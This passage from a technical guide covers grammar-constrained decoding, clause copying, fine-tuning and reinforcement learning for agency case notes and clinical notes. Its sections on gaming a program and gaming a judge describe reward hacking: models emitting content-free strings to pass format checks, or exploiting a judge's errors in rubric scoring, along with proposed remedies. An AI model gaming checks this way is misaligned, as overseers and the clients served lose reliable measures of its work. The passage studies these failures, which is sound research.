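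| No interpretation under "Observations" | A list of banned words | The model uses a synonym |
| Past tense throughout | Very little | A present-tense verb |

The grammar above applies the date rule to the date of the visit, but its "text" parts would still accept "March 13" under "Actions". The agency could ban month names followed by a number, or give each deadline its own field.

Banning words is a weak way to keep a model from expressing banned content. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, asked four small Qwen models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then used a mask to limit them to ten other words, such as "impressive" and "disappointing". The models still conveyed the right verdict for 76 to 86 percent of the reviews, compared with 82 to 95 percent without the mask. Likewise, a model that cannot write "seems overwhelmed" could easily write "appears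 worn down" instead.

Grammars are even less able to enforce tone and relevance. They can't separate details that belong in the note, such as a broken window, from those that don't, such as the color of the curtains.

### How masking distorts a model's choices

Masking can also change which valid document a model writes. Suppose a model begins a client statement with "Client" 10 percent of the time and always continues in a form the grammar allows. It begins with "The" the other 90 percent of the time, but only 1 percent of those continuations are valid.

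| First word | Chance of this start | Chance of a valid continuation | Share of all valid outputs | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Client" | 10% | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| "The" | 90% | 1% | 8% | 90% |

Without a mask, 10 percent of all outputs are valid and start with "Client", and 0.9 percent are valid and start with "The". Among valid outputs, "Client" outnumbers "The" by about 92 to 8. But either word can start a valid sentence, so the mask allows both and leaves their probabilities unchanged. When the model picks "The", the mask forces it into a valid continuation that the model gave a very low probability, so the result may be awkward or false.

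Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, describe this effect with a quantity that they call the *feasible mass*. It is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at one step:

α(h) = sum of π(a | h) over all allowed tokens a

Here h is the text so far, including the prompt, and π is the model's probability before masking. Step 4 of the algorithm divides by α, so the probability of a complete valid output z becomes:

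P_masked(z) = P(z) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

For an output that starts with "Client", every α is 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent. After "The", the feasible mass α drops to 0.01, so the combined probability of the valid outputs rises from 0.9 percent to 0.9 / 0.01, or 90 percent. The formula therefore raises probability most for outputs where the constraint ruled out the most probability mass.

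Generating whole outputs without a mask and discarding the invalid ones would restore the right proportions, but in this example it would take about nine attempts per valid output. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that needs less computation. It multiplies each allowed token's probability by the estimated chance that the finished output will be valid. This gives 0.10 × 1 for "Client" and 0.90 × 0.01 for "The", which restores the ratio of 92 to 8.

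The estimate comes from a small statistical model trained on 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar. It reduced the average distance from the correct proportions by a factor of four to five, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with plain masking. The tests covered database queries and logical expressions, so it is unclear how well the method would work on prose. Another option is to train the language model itself with the mask on, as *GrammarRL* (2026) does.

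### Writing a draft first

Reddy and colleagues' own remedy needs no training. The model first writes a draft without any mask, then writes the final version with the mask on and the draft in its context window. The draft makes the right content more likely at each step, so the mask overrides the model's choices less. For the housing note, the model would write up the visit freely, then rewrite that text in the template.

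They tested this on six open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, counting an answer only if it was both correct and in the required form. These are some of the results on two sets of math problems:

| Parameters | School math, mask only | School math, draft first | Competition math, mask only | Competition math, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 49.4% | 73.9% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
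| 7 billion | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 14 billion | 86.4% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Across all six models and four sets of problems, the average rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. Some of this gain probably comes from the draft, where a model can reason freely through a math problem. A case note needs much less reasoning, so it would probably gain less.

The test closest to professional writing used short summaries. The only judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, chose the draft-first version in about 80 percent of comparisons. But the constraint was a 256-token limit, not a grammar.

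A second pass can also introduce errors, such as dropping a fact to fit the template. An agency that uses this method should keep the draft and compare it with the rewritten version.

### Does masking make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether output format affects how a model answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reviews the conflicting results, including a causal analysis that found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. A good test has to separate the effect of the decoding mask from the effect of asking for a format, because the request alone can affect the answer.

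*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask by giving six open models the same prompt with and without the mask. Formatting made a significant difference in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to cause it. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and the mask by 1.6.

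The problem may be fading. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored no lower on average when asked for a format. One exception occurred with masking, when GPT-5.4 nano's math score fell by 59 points because it had to answer in XML. An agency should therefore test masking on its own model and format.

Lee and colleagues also tested writing. When Qwen3-32B had to write in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, a judge's quality score fell from 56.7 to 49.9, even though no mask was used. The score fell about as much when the judge saw the text without the markup, so the prose itself was worse. When the model wrote the text first and formatted it in a second step, the score fell by only half a point.

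Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about masking. On the competition math problems, asking for JSON lowered their six models' scores by at most 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28. But this comparison counted an unmasked answer as correct even if it was not valid JSON. In their main results, where an answer also had to be valid, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.0 percent with the request alone and 47.6 percent with the mask. The other five models also did about as well or slightly better with the mask. If the prompts were the same, most of the apparent loss came from correct answers that were not valid JSON, which software that accepts only valid records would have rejected anyway.

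### A proof, and its limits

Nguyen and colleagues proved that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer if that answer satisfies the constraint and the prompt and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without masking.

The proof follows from the formula for a masked output. For a correct answer Y:

P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T) ≥ P(Y)

Each α is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot make the result smaller. If the mask removes any token the model might have chosen along the way, the probability of the correct answer rises.

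This is compatible with the distortion described above. Suppose the correct client statement is the one that starts with "Client", and the model writes it 10 percent of the time with or without a mask. Masking raises the probability of a valid output that starts with "The" from 0.9 to 90 percent, because these outputs take all the probability that invalid outputs had. Masking is then no worse than accepting the model's first attempt, but it is much worse than discarding invalid attempts and trying again, which would produce the correct statement 92 percent of the time.

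The mask also makes errors harder to notice. Without it, a program can reject the 89 percent of outputs that are visibly invalid, but with it, every output passes the format check even though 90 percent are wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6 percent when it reasoned freely and then gave a masked answer, the same as without the mask. When the mask also required exactly four letters, the score rose to 71.0 percent. For the much stronger Qwen3.5-27B, the two constraints together raised the score from 93.9 to 95.7 percent. Limiting a status field to the agency's own list of values could improve a case record in the same way.

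The proof does not apply when the model has to reason inside the required format, because the mask then changes the reasoning too. Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8 percent on the names task when its reasoning had to be part of the JSON, but 65.2 percent when the mask began after the reasoning. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 88.9 and 92.8 percent.

### When the grammar is wrong

A grammar can break the proof's other condition by forbidding acceptable output. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a model that puts valid JSON inside a markdown code block. Many programs would accept this, but a strict schema blocks it at the first character.

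In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a mask that enforced most of TypeScript's rules but wrongly rejected some legal code, such as a call to a function defined later in the file. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3 percent of one set of problems without the mask and 72.3 percent with it. With the mask, the model never finished writing some programs, because the mask had pushed it into text that it would otherwise almost never write.

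In a separate experiment with syntax rules, a complete grammar improved results by 2.5 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54 percent for a 2-billion-parameter one. Incomplete grammars reduced results by up to 97 percent.

Professional templates have exceptions that are easy to forget. If the housing grammar requires at least one sentence starting "Ms. R. stated that", a model writing up a visit when nobody was home would have to invent a statement. The grammar should allow "None recorded" under every heading that could be empty.

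### Small models

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 percent, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. As in Reddy and colleagues' tests, many of the lost correct answers had been in invalid JSON. The share of outputs that were both valid and correct barely changed, from 12.0 to 11.0 percent, while the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent.

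The result of another of Ray's tests is harder to explain. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All its entries were valid with or without the mask, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5 percent without the mask to 48.0 percent with it. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, the model entered 180 minutes when the user had asked for 30.

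The proof rules out such a drop if the prompt was the same and the mask allowed every entry that the checker accepted. So the mask may have blocked some acceptable entries, for example by fixing the order or spacing of the fields, or the runs may have differed in some other way. An agency that tracked only validity would have missed the drop.

Chavan found the opposite pattern in five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Masking with XGrammar made every output valid and raised content accuracy in the four models that had room to improve, including from 77.1 to 98.6 percent in Llama 3.2 1B. Chavan's tasks mostly involved arranging given facts, such as the details on a receipt, while Ray's often required the model to work something out. Case notes are closer to Chavan's tasks, of which there were only 14.

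Masking corrected errors such as a price entered as text instead of a number, but it did not correct misunderstandings. One task required a web search and an email. The smallest model left out the email with or without the mask, because the schema required only one action. Llama 3.2 1B included both actions and received full marks, but the body of its email contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Similarly, a mask can guarantee that a case note includes a heading, but not that the text beneath it is useful.

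### Valid records with wrong values

Larger models also fill valid records with wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with the correct one. The texts were encyclopedia passages, scanned documents converted to text, and meeting transcripts. Every model produced valid JSON that fit the schema more than 84 percent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right.

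| Model | Valid records | Correct values | Records with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.5% | 66.7% | 36.2% |

The last column leaves out the meetings. It resembles a strict score, and even the best model got only about half the records completely right. The scoring is harsh, since "United States" counts as wrong if the expected value is "American". Singh and colleagues also turned reasoning off where they could, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

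The meetings were by far the hardest. The best model got only 23.7 percent of the values right, though that figure depends on the strict scoring. One discussion described a target market aged 15 to 35, but a model entered "25 to 35". A schema cannot catch such an error. These results should concern agencies that fill in forms from recorded interviews.

In a small test on the meetings, Singh and colleagues also had the model providers enforce the schema. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, valid records rose from 86.0 to 95.6 percent and correct values from 23.7 to 27.0 percent. For GPT-5.4, valid records fell from 86.9 to 80.8 percent. The cause is unclear, but an agency should check the records even when the provider promises to enforce the schema.

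### Copying a clause from a document

If mandatory wording is always the same, a grammar can contain it or ordinary code can insert it. Wording is harder to enforce when the model has to find it in another document, such as a clause in a lease or a client's exact words in a transcript, because a fixed grammar cannot list that text in advance.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, found two common errors in such copying. A model can drift inside the passage, replacing a word with a more familiar one, or it can run past the end and continue with the next clause. They traced both to the *source margin*, which is the score of the next token in the source minus the score of its strongest competitor:

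margin = logit(source token) − highest logit of any other token

The margin is large for most correctly copied tokens. Drift tends to happen where the margin falls slightly below zero, so the model picks another token. The model tends to overrun when the margin stays slightly above zero after the passage should have ended.

Their method, CopyGen, adds small trained components to a model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It makes three decisions:

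1. **When to copy.** The software measures how much of the most recent output also appears, word for word, in the source. If the match is long enough, a trained component decides whether to start copying.
2. **How far to copy.** Another component proposes a length. On scientific articles, the median proposal was 197 tokens, of which the next step accepted 140.
3. **When to stop.** The model scores each token in the proposed passage, and a third component adds a small correction to each margin. CopyGen copies up to the first token whose corrected margin is not above zero.

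Suppose a lease says, "The landlord shall repair reported defects within 30 days. The tenant shall report defects promptly." The model has to copy only the first sentence. The margins here are invented:

| Next token in the lease | Margin | Correction | Corrected margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shall" | −0.3 | +0.8 | 0.5 | Copy |
| "repair" | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | Copy |
| "The" (second sentence) | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 | Stop |

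Without the corrections, the model would have written "will" instead of "shall" and then continued into the tenant's duties. The corrections account for almost all of CopyGen's gain in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across four kinds of text fell from 77.0 to 60.5 percent, about the same as without CopyGen.

### Results on contracts

On contracts, the models had to find the requested clauses and reproduce them inside a JSON record. An answer counted only if every character was right:

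| Model | Alone | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 13.5% | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 34.8% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2% | 22.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

CopyGen helped the models before fine-tuning, but the best of them still failed on almost two thirds of the contracts. Fine-tuning helped far more. Adding CopyGen to the fine-tuned models barely improved their accuracy but made them about 3.6 times as fast. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, scored 56.0 percent without fine-tuning or CopyGen.

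Without fine-tuning, an answer could fail because the model chose the wrong clause or formatted the record differently, so the low scores do not mean that the models usually miscopy clauses. Fine-tuning also teaches models to choose the right clause and format the record as expected, which probably explains much of its advantage.

CopyGen helped more with random strings of characters, which resemble long reference numbers. It raised the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's score on these from 56.0 to 90.4 percent. Such strings have no meaning to guide the model, so each character adds another chance of a copying error.

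An ordinary mask that allowed only text found in the source scored zero on the contracts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the JSON format, in which a copied clause must be inside a quoted string. Such a mask also cannot detect where the requested clause ends.

CopyGen needs training examples and access to the model's internal scores, so it works only with open models. If the clauses in a document are numbered, an agency could instead have the model give the clause number and have ordinary code copy the text. The model could still pick the wrong clause, but it could not change the wording. For unnumbered text, such as a transcript, a program can search the source for each quotation. This will catch changed wording but not a quotation that runs on too long, because the extra words are in the source too.

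## Fine-tuning on a domain's own documents

Fine-tuning changes a model's default writing style, while prompts, masks and rule engines work around it. After fine-tuning, a request for a case note with no style instructions produces something close to the agency's own notes. Fine-tuning also improved accuracy on the contract test far more than CopyGen did.

### How training moves the default

Each training example pairs source material, such as the transcript of a visit, with the finished document. The software feeds both to the model and measures the probability that the model gave to each correct token of the document. Training reduces a quantity called the *loss*:

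loss = −(1/n) × [log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the source and any instructions, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the finished document. If the agency's note contains "2026" and the model gave that token a probability of 28 percent, the token adds 1.27 to the sum. At 99 percent it would add 0.01. After training on enough notes, the model writes dates the agency's way without an instruction.

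The sum covers only the response tokens. If it also covered the source, the model would learn to write transcripts as well as notes.

Fine-tuning weights every response token equally in the loss, which works better for teaching style than for teaching binding conventions. In a 400-token note, a 20-token closing sentence gets only a twentieth of the weight, even though one wrong word in it breaks a rule.

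Updating every weight takes a lot of memory. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the *rank* r is small. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 weights, but its correction at rank 16 has only 16 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 32,768.

*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization* (Shernazarov, Svitsov and Shi, 2026) used these settings on Flan-T5-Large, a Google model with 783 million weights. Correcting 144 such matrices meant training 4.7 million weights, or 0.6 percent of the total. Training took 25.4 hours instead of 70.9, and the correction, called an *adapter*, was about 18 megabytes instead of 3 gigabytes. An office could easily store a separate adapter for each kind of document.

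### What the model learns from past authors

The loss treats a binding convention, a local habit and an error in the same way. Suppose that 70 percent of an agency's old notes have "March 9, 2026" and 30 percent have "2026-03-09", and that nothing in the source predicts which. If the model gives the first form a probability of p, its average loss on that choice is:

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p is 0.7, so a perfectly trained model would break the date rule in 70 percent of its notes. Real records can be that inconsistent. Only a third of the housing notes that Lin and colleagues studied used the past tense throughout.

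Training can also override the prompt. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 9,250 pairs of synthetic medical conversations and SOAP notes. Their prompt asked for full-word headings such as "Subjective", but the fine-tuned model wrote "S:", "O:", "A:" and "P:" in all 250 test notes, the format used in its training data. GPT-4.1, with the same prompt but no fine-tuning, used the requested headings in all 248 notes it produced. At a clinic that requires the full words, the fine-tuned model's strict score would be zero.

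The model can also learn to invent facts. A judge model flagged ten serious unsupported claims in 250 reference notes from the same synthetic collection, including a medication that never came up in the conversation. Hospital discharge summaries have a similar problem. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, trained models to write them from the notes of each hospital stay. The summaries averaged 1,803 words and the notes 1,553. Rodrigues and Lopes concluded that some of the information, such as follow-up instructions, was often missing from the notes. When a model trains on such pairs, supplying details that are missing from its input lowers its loss.

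A fine-tuned model also reproduces the omissions in its training notes. GPT-4.1 marked an average of 3.44 missing items per note with phrases such as "Not documented", while the fine-tuned Gemma marked none. An agency that wants "None recorded" under an empty heading needs training notes that use that phrase.

Old notes therefore need cleaning before they become training data. A program can reject notes with wrong headings or dates, but a person or a judge model has to check each note's facts against the source.

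### Training compared with a grammar

Ahn, Son and Yu (2026), in *STAGE*, compared training directly with constrained decoding. Their task was to read a report and fill in a JSON record that follows a given schema. To get reliable training data, they started from spreadsheets. Language models wrote a report around each table and proposed a record, and a program discarded the example if any value in the record was missing from the table. They then trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B on 18,560 examples and tested it on 851 others:

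| Qwen3-4B | Records that fit the schema | Correct values | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.1% | 69.1% | 38.4% |
| Untrained, with grammar | 95.2% | 66.9% | 34.3% |
| Trained | 98.2% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained, with grammar | 94.1% | 88.5% | 74.5% |

The untrained rows leave out 53 schemas that the grammar software could not process. On the full test, training raised exact matches by 36 percentage points and correct values by 22. The grammar improved only the fit to the schema, and it improved that less than training did.

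Adding the grammar to the trained model made its records fit the schema less often. Ahn and colleagues explain that the grammar could only remove tokens that the trained model would have written correctly. But a grammar that enforced the whole schema could not make a finished record invalid, so this one must have missed some rules. The untrained model's output also suggests this, since 4.8 percent of the records it wrote with the grammar broke the schema, and almost none of those were malformed JSON. The drop is a reason to test a grammar tool before adding it to a trained model, but it doesn't show that a complete grammar would do harm.

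The choice of training data mattered more than fine-tuning itself. Three other datasets meant to teach structured output made the same model worse. The most harmful, a collection of function calls, lowered the share of records that fit the schema by 47.9 percentage points and the share of correct values by 34.5.

The large gains also come from a test built the same way as the training data. On 194 real documents, such as tax forms and procurement schedules, training still raised the share of records that fit the schema from 78.0 to 84.9 percent, but the gain in accuracy did not carry over, and correct values fell from 39.1 to 34.5 percent.

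### Training compared with prompting for style

For style, Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, ranks LoRA first, prompting second and a method called n-gram control third. An *n-gram* model is a table of how often each token follows the one or two before it in some collection of texts. The third method uses the table to adjust the language model's logits at each step:

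z′ = z + λ × (0.1 log P₁ + 0.3 log P₂ + 0.6 log P₃)

P₁ is how common the token is in the collection, P₂ and P₃ are its probabilities given the previous token and the previous two tokens, and λ (lambda) sets the strength. Ahmed tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and measured style by *perplexity*, which is low when a text's word sequences are common in the collection.

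LoRA lowered perplexity by 93.3 percent for news headlines. A one-line prompt to write like Cervantes lowered it by 76.7 percent for *Don Quixote*. N-gram control lowered it by 24.7 percent for *Don Quixote* at one low setting, but made the style worse at every setting for headlines and scientific abstracts. LoRA and prompting were never tested on the same target, so these results don't show which is better. Perplexity also doesn't measure the use of headings or required sentences.

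The poor result for n-gram control may come from the formula. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the method changes only tokens that appear in the table, so it lowers the scores of words typical of the target style and leaves all other words alone. At full strength, a token that follows the previous two in 10 percent of cases loses about 1.4 from the last term, while a token that never appears in the collection loses nothing. This would explain why the share of word pairs that also occur in *Don Quixote* fell from 47.8 to 14.1 percent as the strength increased. A corrected version might do better.

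### A small clinical model with a checker

Fatehi and colleagues at the health services company Optum built a system around their fine-tuned model. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks each note for unsupported claims, missing facts and material in the wrong section. If the note fails, the fine-tuned model rewrites it, but the software keeps the new text only for sections the judge flagged. If the note still fails after three rounds, GPT-4.1 writes it from scratch.

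| | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted on the first draft | 26.8% | 74.8% |
| Accepted within three rounds | 75.2% | 98.4% |
| Word overlap with the reference note, first draft (ROUGE-L) | 0.536 | 0.381 |

Together the two models produced acceptable notes for 99.6 percent of the conversations, and only 62 of 250 went to GPT-4.1. But a note cost about 20 cents, compared with 12 cents for GPT-4.1 alone, because the weaker model needed more rounds of judging. The judge also ran on an outside service, so a clinic that uses this design to keep records on site would also have to run the judge locally.

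The fine-tuned model mainly struggled to organize its notes. Over half of its rejected notes had problems such as a diagnosis in the section for examination findings, even though it had trained on 9,250 examples with information in the right sections. The test only partly measured form, because the software accepted either style of heading before the judge saw the note. The judge also favored exhaustive notes and would have accepted only 32.4 percent of the reference notes, so a clinic wouldn't necessarily find fault with a note the judge rejected.

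### Why word overlap can mislead

The fine-tuned model's first drafts were much closer in wording to the reference notes, but the judge accepted them about a third as often (last row of the table). When the model revised 183 of its notes, completeness improved in 176 and word overlap with the reference notes fell in 165.

ROUGE, the usual overlap score, compares a draft with one reference text. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Suppose a draft ends, "The caseworker informed the client of the right to review this record." It shares eleven of twelve words with the housing template's closing sentence, so both scores are 92 percent, but it breaks the rule. A draft that matched the reference except for having all four headings in the wrong order would still score 100 percent on ROUGE-1. A note that follows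 every rule in different words could score far lower than either of these drafts.

The discharge-summary results are hard to interpret. Fine-tuning on about 20,000 hospital stays barely changed ROUGE-1, from 21.6 to 22.3 percent for Mistral 7B and from 14.2 to 14.0 percent for Llama 2 7B. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one example in its prompt, scored 30.9 percent. But Rodrigues and Lopes gave the commercial models a list of section headings and the open models only a single sentence of instructions. They note that the prescribed order of sections may have lowered the commercial models' scores.

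A clinician who rated three summaries from each model preferred GPT-4 with one example, although it and the fine-tuned Mistral both had a ROUGE-1 of 22.3. The sample is tiny and the models are old, so the study is weak evidence against fine-tuning and almost no evidence about whether fine-tuning teaches a template.

Many clinical studies have the same limitation, because their scores would not reveal a missing heading. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, used LoRA on 26,104 discharge summaries and reported a ROUGE-1 of 0.58. They also presented a separate program for checking facts. Shernazarov and colleagues found that LoRA beat full fine-tuning, but only on measures of overlap and similarity of meaning.

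### Rewarding rules instead of imitating documents

Reinforcement learning avoids copying past authors' mistakes. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program or a judge scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score can come directly from the specification. *VerIF* (2025), for example, uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to check everything else. The housing template's rules divide in roughly the same way.

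Rewards of this kind teach rule following better than imitation does. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), reinforcement learning improved models of several sizes on every benchmark of the kind they were trained for, while supervised fine-tuning helped little and sometimes made them worse. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports scores above 90 percent in most IFEval categories after reinforcement learning. Scores were lower on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar rules, so an agency should train a model on its own rules instead of relying on training with general ones.

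The formula for the reward needs care. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a small model to turn manufacturing records into JSON, with this as one of the rewards:

reward = (share of matching fields + length ratio) / 2

The length ratio is 1 when the record is as long as the correct one. A valid record of the right length with every value wrong would therefore score 0.5, and one with nine of ten fields right would score 0.95. In a regulated factory, both records might be unusable.

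Rules of form can also carry little weight when they are scored together with other criteria. According to the prompt in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025), the score is an F1 over a list of required facts and headings. If a list had 36 facts and 4 headings, a note with all the facts and no headings would still score about 0.95.

### How models game a program

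A program that checks only form will accept a document with no content. For the housing template, a note with only the four headings and the closing sentence would pass all three rules a program can check, because it has no dates that could be wrong.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues found the same thing in practice in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). A panel of judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one question 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00.

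Training on such checks makes this worse. The usual reward is the share of rules that an answer satisfies, which is the per-rule score. Across five versions of small models, training with it had this effect:

| | Rules satisfied on IFBench | Quality of the answer (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.5 |
| Reward for rules only | 44.9% | 3.0 |
| Reward for rules, with CALIF | 34.6% | 4.6 |

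CALIF, the researchers' remedy, measures how likely the original model would be to write the answer if given the question without the rules. An irrelevant string of numbers would be very unlikely. Simply rewarding likelihood led models to repeat predictable phrases, so CALIF sets two limits. The lower limit is the likelihood of the original model's answer to the full prompt, and the upper limit is that of its answer to the question alone. An answer between the limits gets a small bonus if it satisfies at least one rule. An answer above the upper limit gets nothing, and one below the lower limit gets only the ordinary reward.

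CALIF kept less than half of the gain in rule following, so it is a compromise. It may also suit professional documents poorly, because its bonus favors text that is likely without any rules. That is, by definition, text in the default register, so the bonus could pull a case note back toward the style the agency wants to remove. Yoon and colleagues did not test this.

A simpler safeguard is to also check whether the answer does what the user wanted. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses a language model for this check and gives a reward only if the answer passes it and every rule. This rewards the strict score, and an empty case note would earn nothing. The check requires an extra model call for every practice answer.

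### How models game a judge

Using a judge to score the whole checklist, or *rubric*, introduces the judge's errors into training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. A panel of three stronger models checked the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria newly marked as satisfied early in training and 65 percent by the end. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

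In a third of these errors, the criterion had two parts and the judge accepted an answer that satisfied only one. An agency can prevent many of them by giving each requirement its own line, for example by splitting "Attribute each statement to the client and give its date" into two rules.

A stronger judge cannot fix an incomplete rubric. After training with the stronger judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the new answers, but models that judged overall quality preferred the answers from before training. The new answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A casework rubric that lists only what a note must contain would push the model to include unnecessary detail. Such detail can harm a client, so the rubric also needs rules about what to leave out.

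Some errors are too rare to find by checking ordinary drafts. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a flaw, and the judge mistakenly scores drafts with that flaw a full point higher. Under the formula for preference training, with β at 0.1, training would multiply the weight of those drafts by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the flaw would then appear in 96 percent of drafts. An expert who reviewed 100 drafts before training would have a 90 percent chance of seeing none with the flaw.

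Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) at Abridge, which makes software for clinical notes, propose a way to reduce gaming of the judge in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They first train a trial model against the judge and have experts review its output, with extra weight on unusual drafts. They then use the experts' labels to correct the judge before the real training begins. In tests on clinical notes, this reduced the gaming, while correcting the judge with labels on the original model's drafts did not.

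Other remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs its defects before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of it at each training step so that the model never trains against a fixed rubric. *Rubric Dropout* also suggests scoring the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge, and treating a divergence between their scores during training as a useful warning sign.

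Clinical results need this kind of independent check. In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model to write Thai SOAP notes, with separate rewards for format, completeness, factual support and two aspects of its reasoning. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on completeness by over 10 points. However, the test's completeness score was also one of the training rewards, so part of the gain may reflect the judge's preferences. The main results cover facts and similarity to doctors' notes, but not how often the format was right.

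### Weaker instruction following

Fine-tuning for one task can damage a model's ability to follow other instructions. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three small models on 9,600 questions with short factual answers. Accuracy on IFEval fell by an average of 45 percentage points, and in one case from 71 to 9 percent. The typical answer to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. One model, asked for a letter entirely in lowercase, wrote a single sentence that began with a capital.

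Compliance with rules about length fell least, by 11 points. It fell by at least 55 points for rules about format, required openings and endings, and combinations of rules, which is worrying because these most resemble binding conventions.

An agency's notes are much longer than these training answers, which averaged about 30 tokens, so the damage might be smaller. Even short answers don't always cause damage. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), training on 42,000 examples with one-token answers left Qwen3-8B's IFEval score unchanged at about 85 percent. The French study *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025) found an improvement after training on instructions generated from a domain's documents. The studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ, so the only safe course is to run a general test before and after training.

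In Shi and colleagues' tests, LoRA reduced the damage to general performance but also reduced the gain on the new facts. Scores on five general benchmarks fell by an average of 13.7 points with LoRA, compared with 28.1 for full fine-tuning, while scores on the new facts rose by 5.1 points instead of 15.2. In their own method, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions before training. During training, a second term in the loss keeps the model's token probabilities on those answers close to the original ones. With this method, general scores fell by only 2.4 points and scores on the new facts rose by 15.5.

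A model that writes only one kind of note may not need general skills unless a caseworker adds a request, such as to leave out an address because the client is in danger.

### When the template changes

An agency that relies on a prompt can adopt a new template by editing the text. With a fine-tuned model, the 250 notes with the wrong headings suggest that an edit may have no effect. The agency has to repeat most of the work:

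1. Convert the training notes. A script can rename headings and reformat dates, but if the new template requires a section on barriers, someone has to find those facts in the old source material.
2. Train a new adapter on the converted notes, starting from the original model so that the old habits don't remain.
3. Update any program or rubric that supplies rewards.
4. Test every rule again, including those that did not change.

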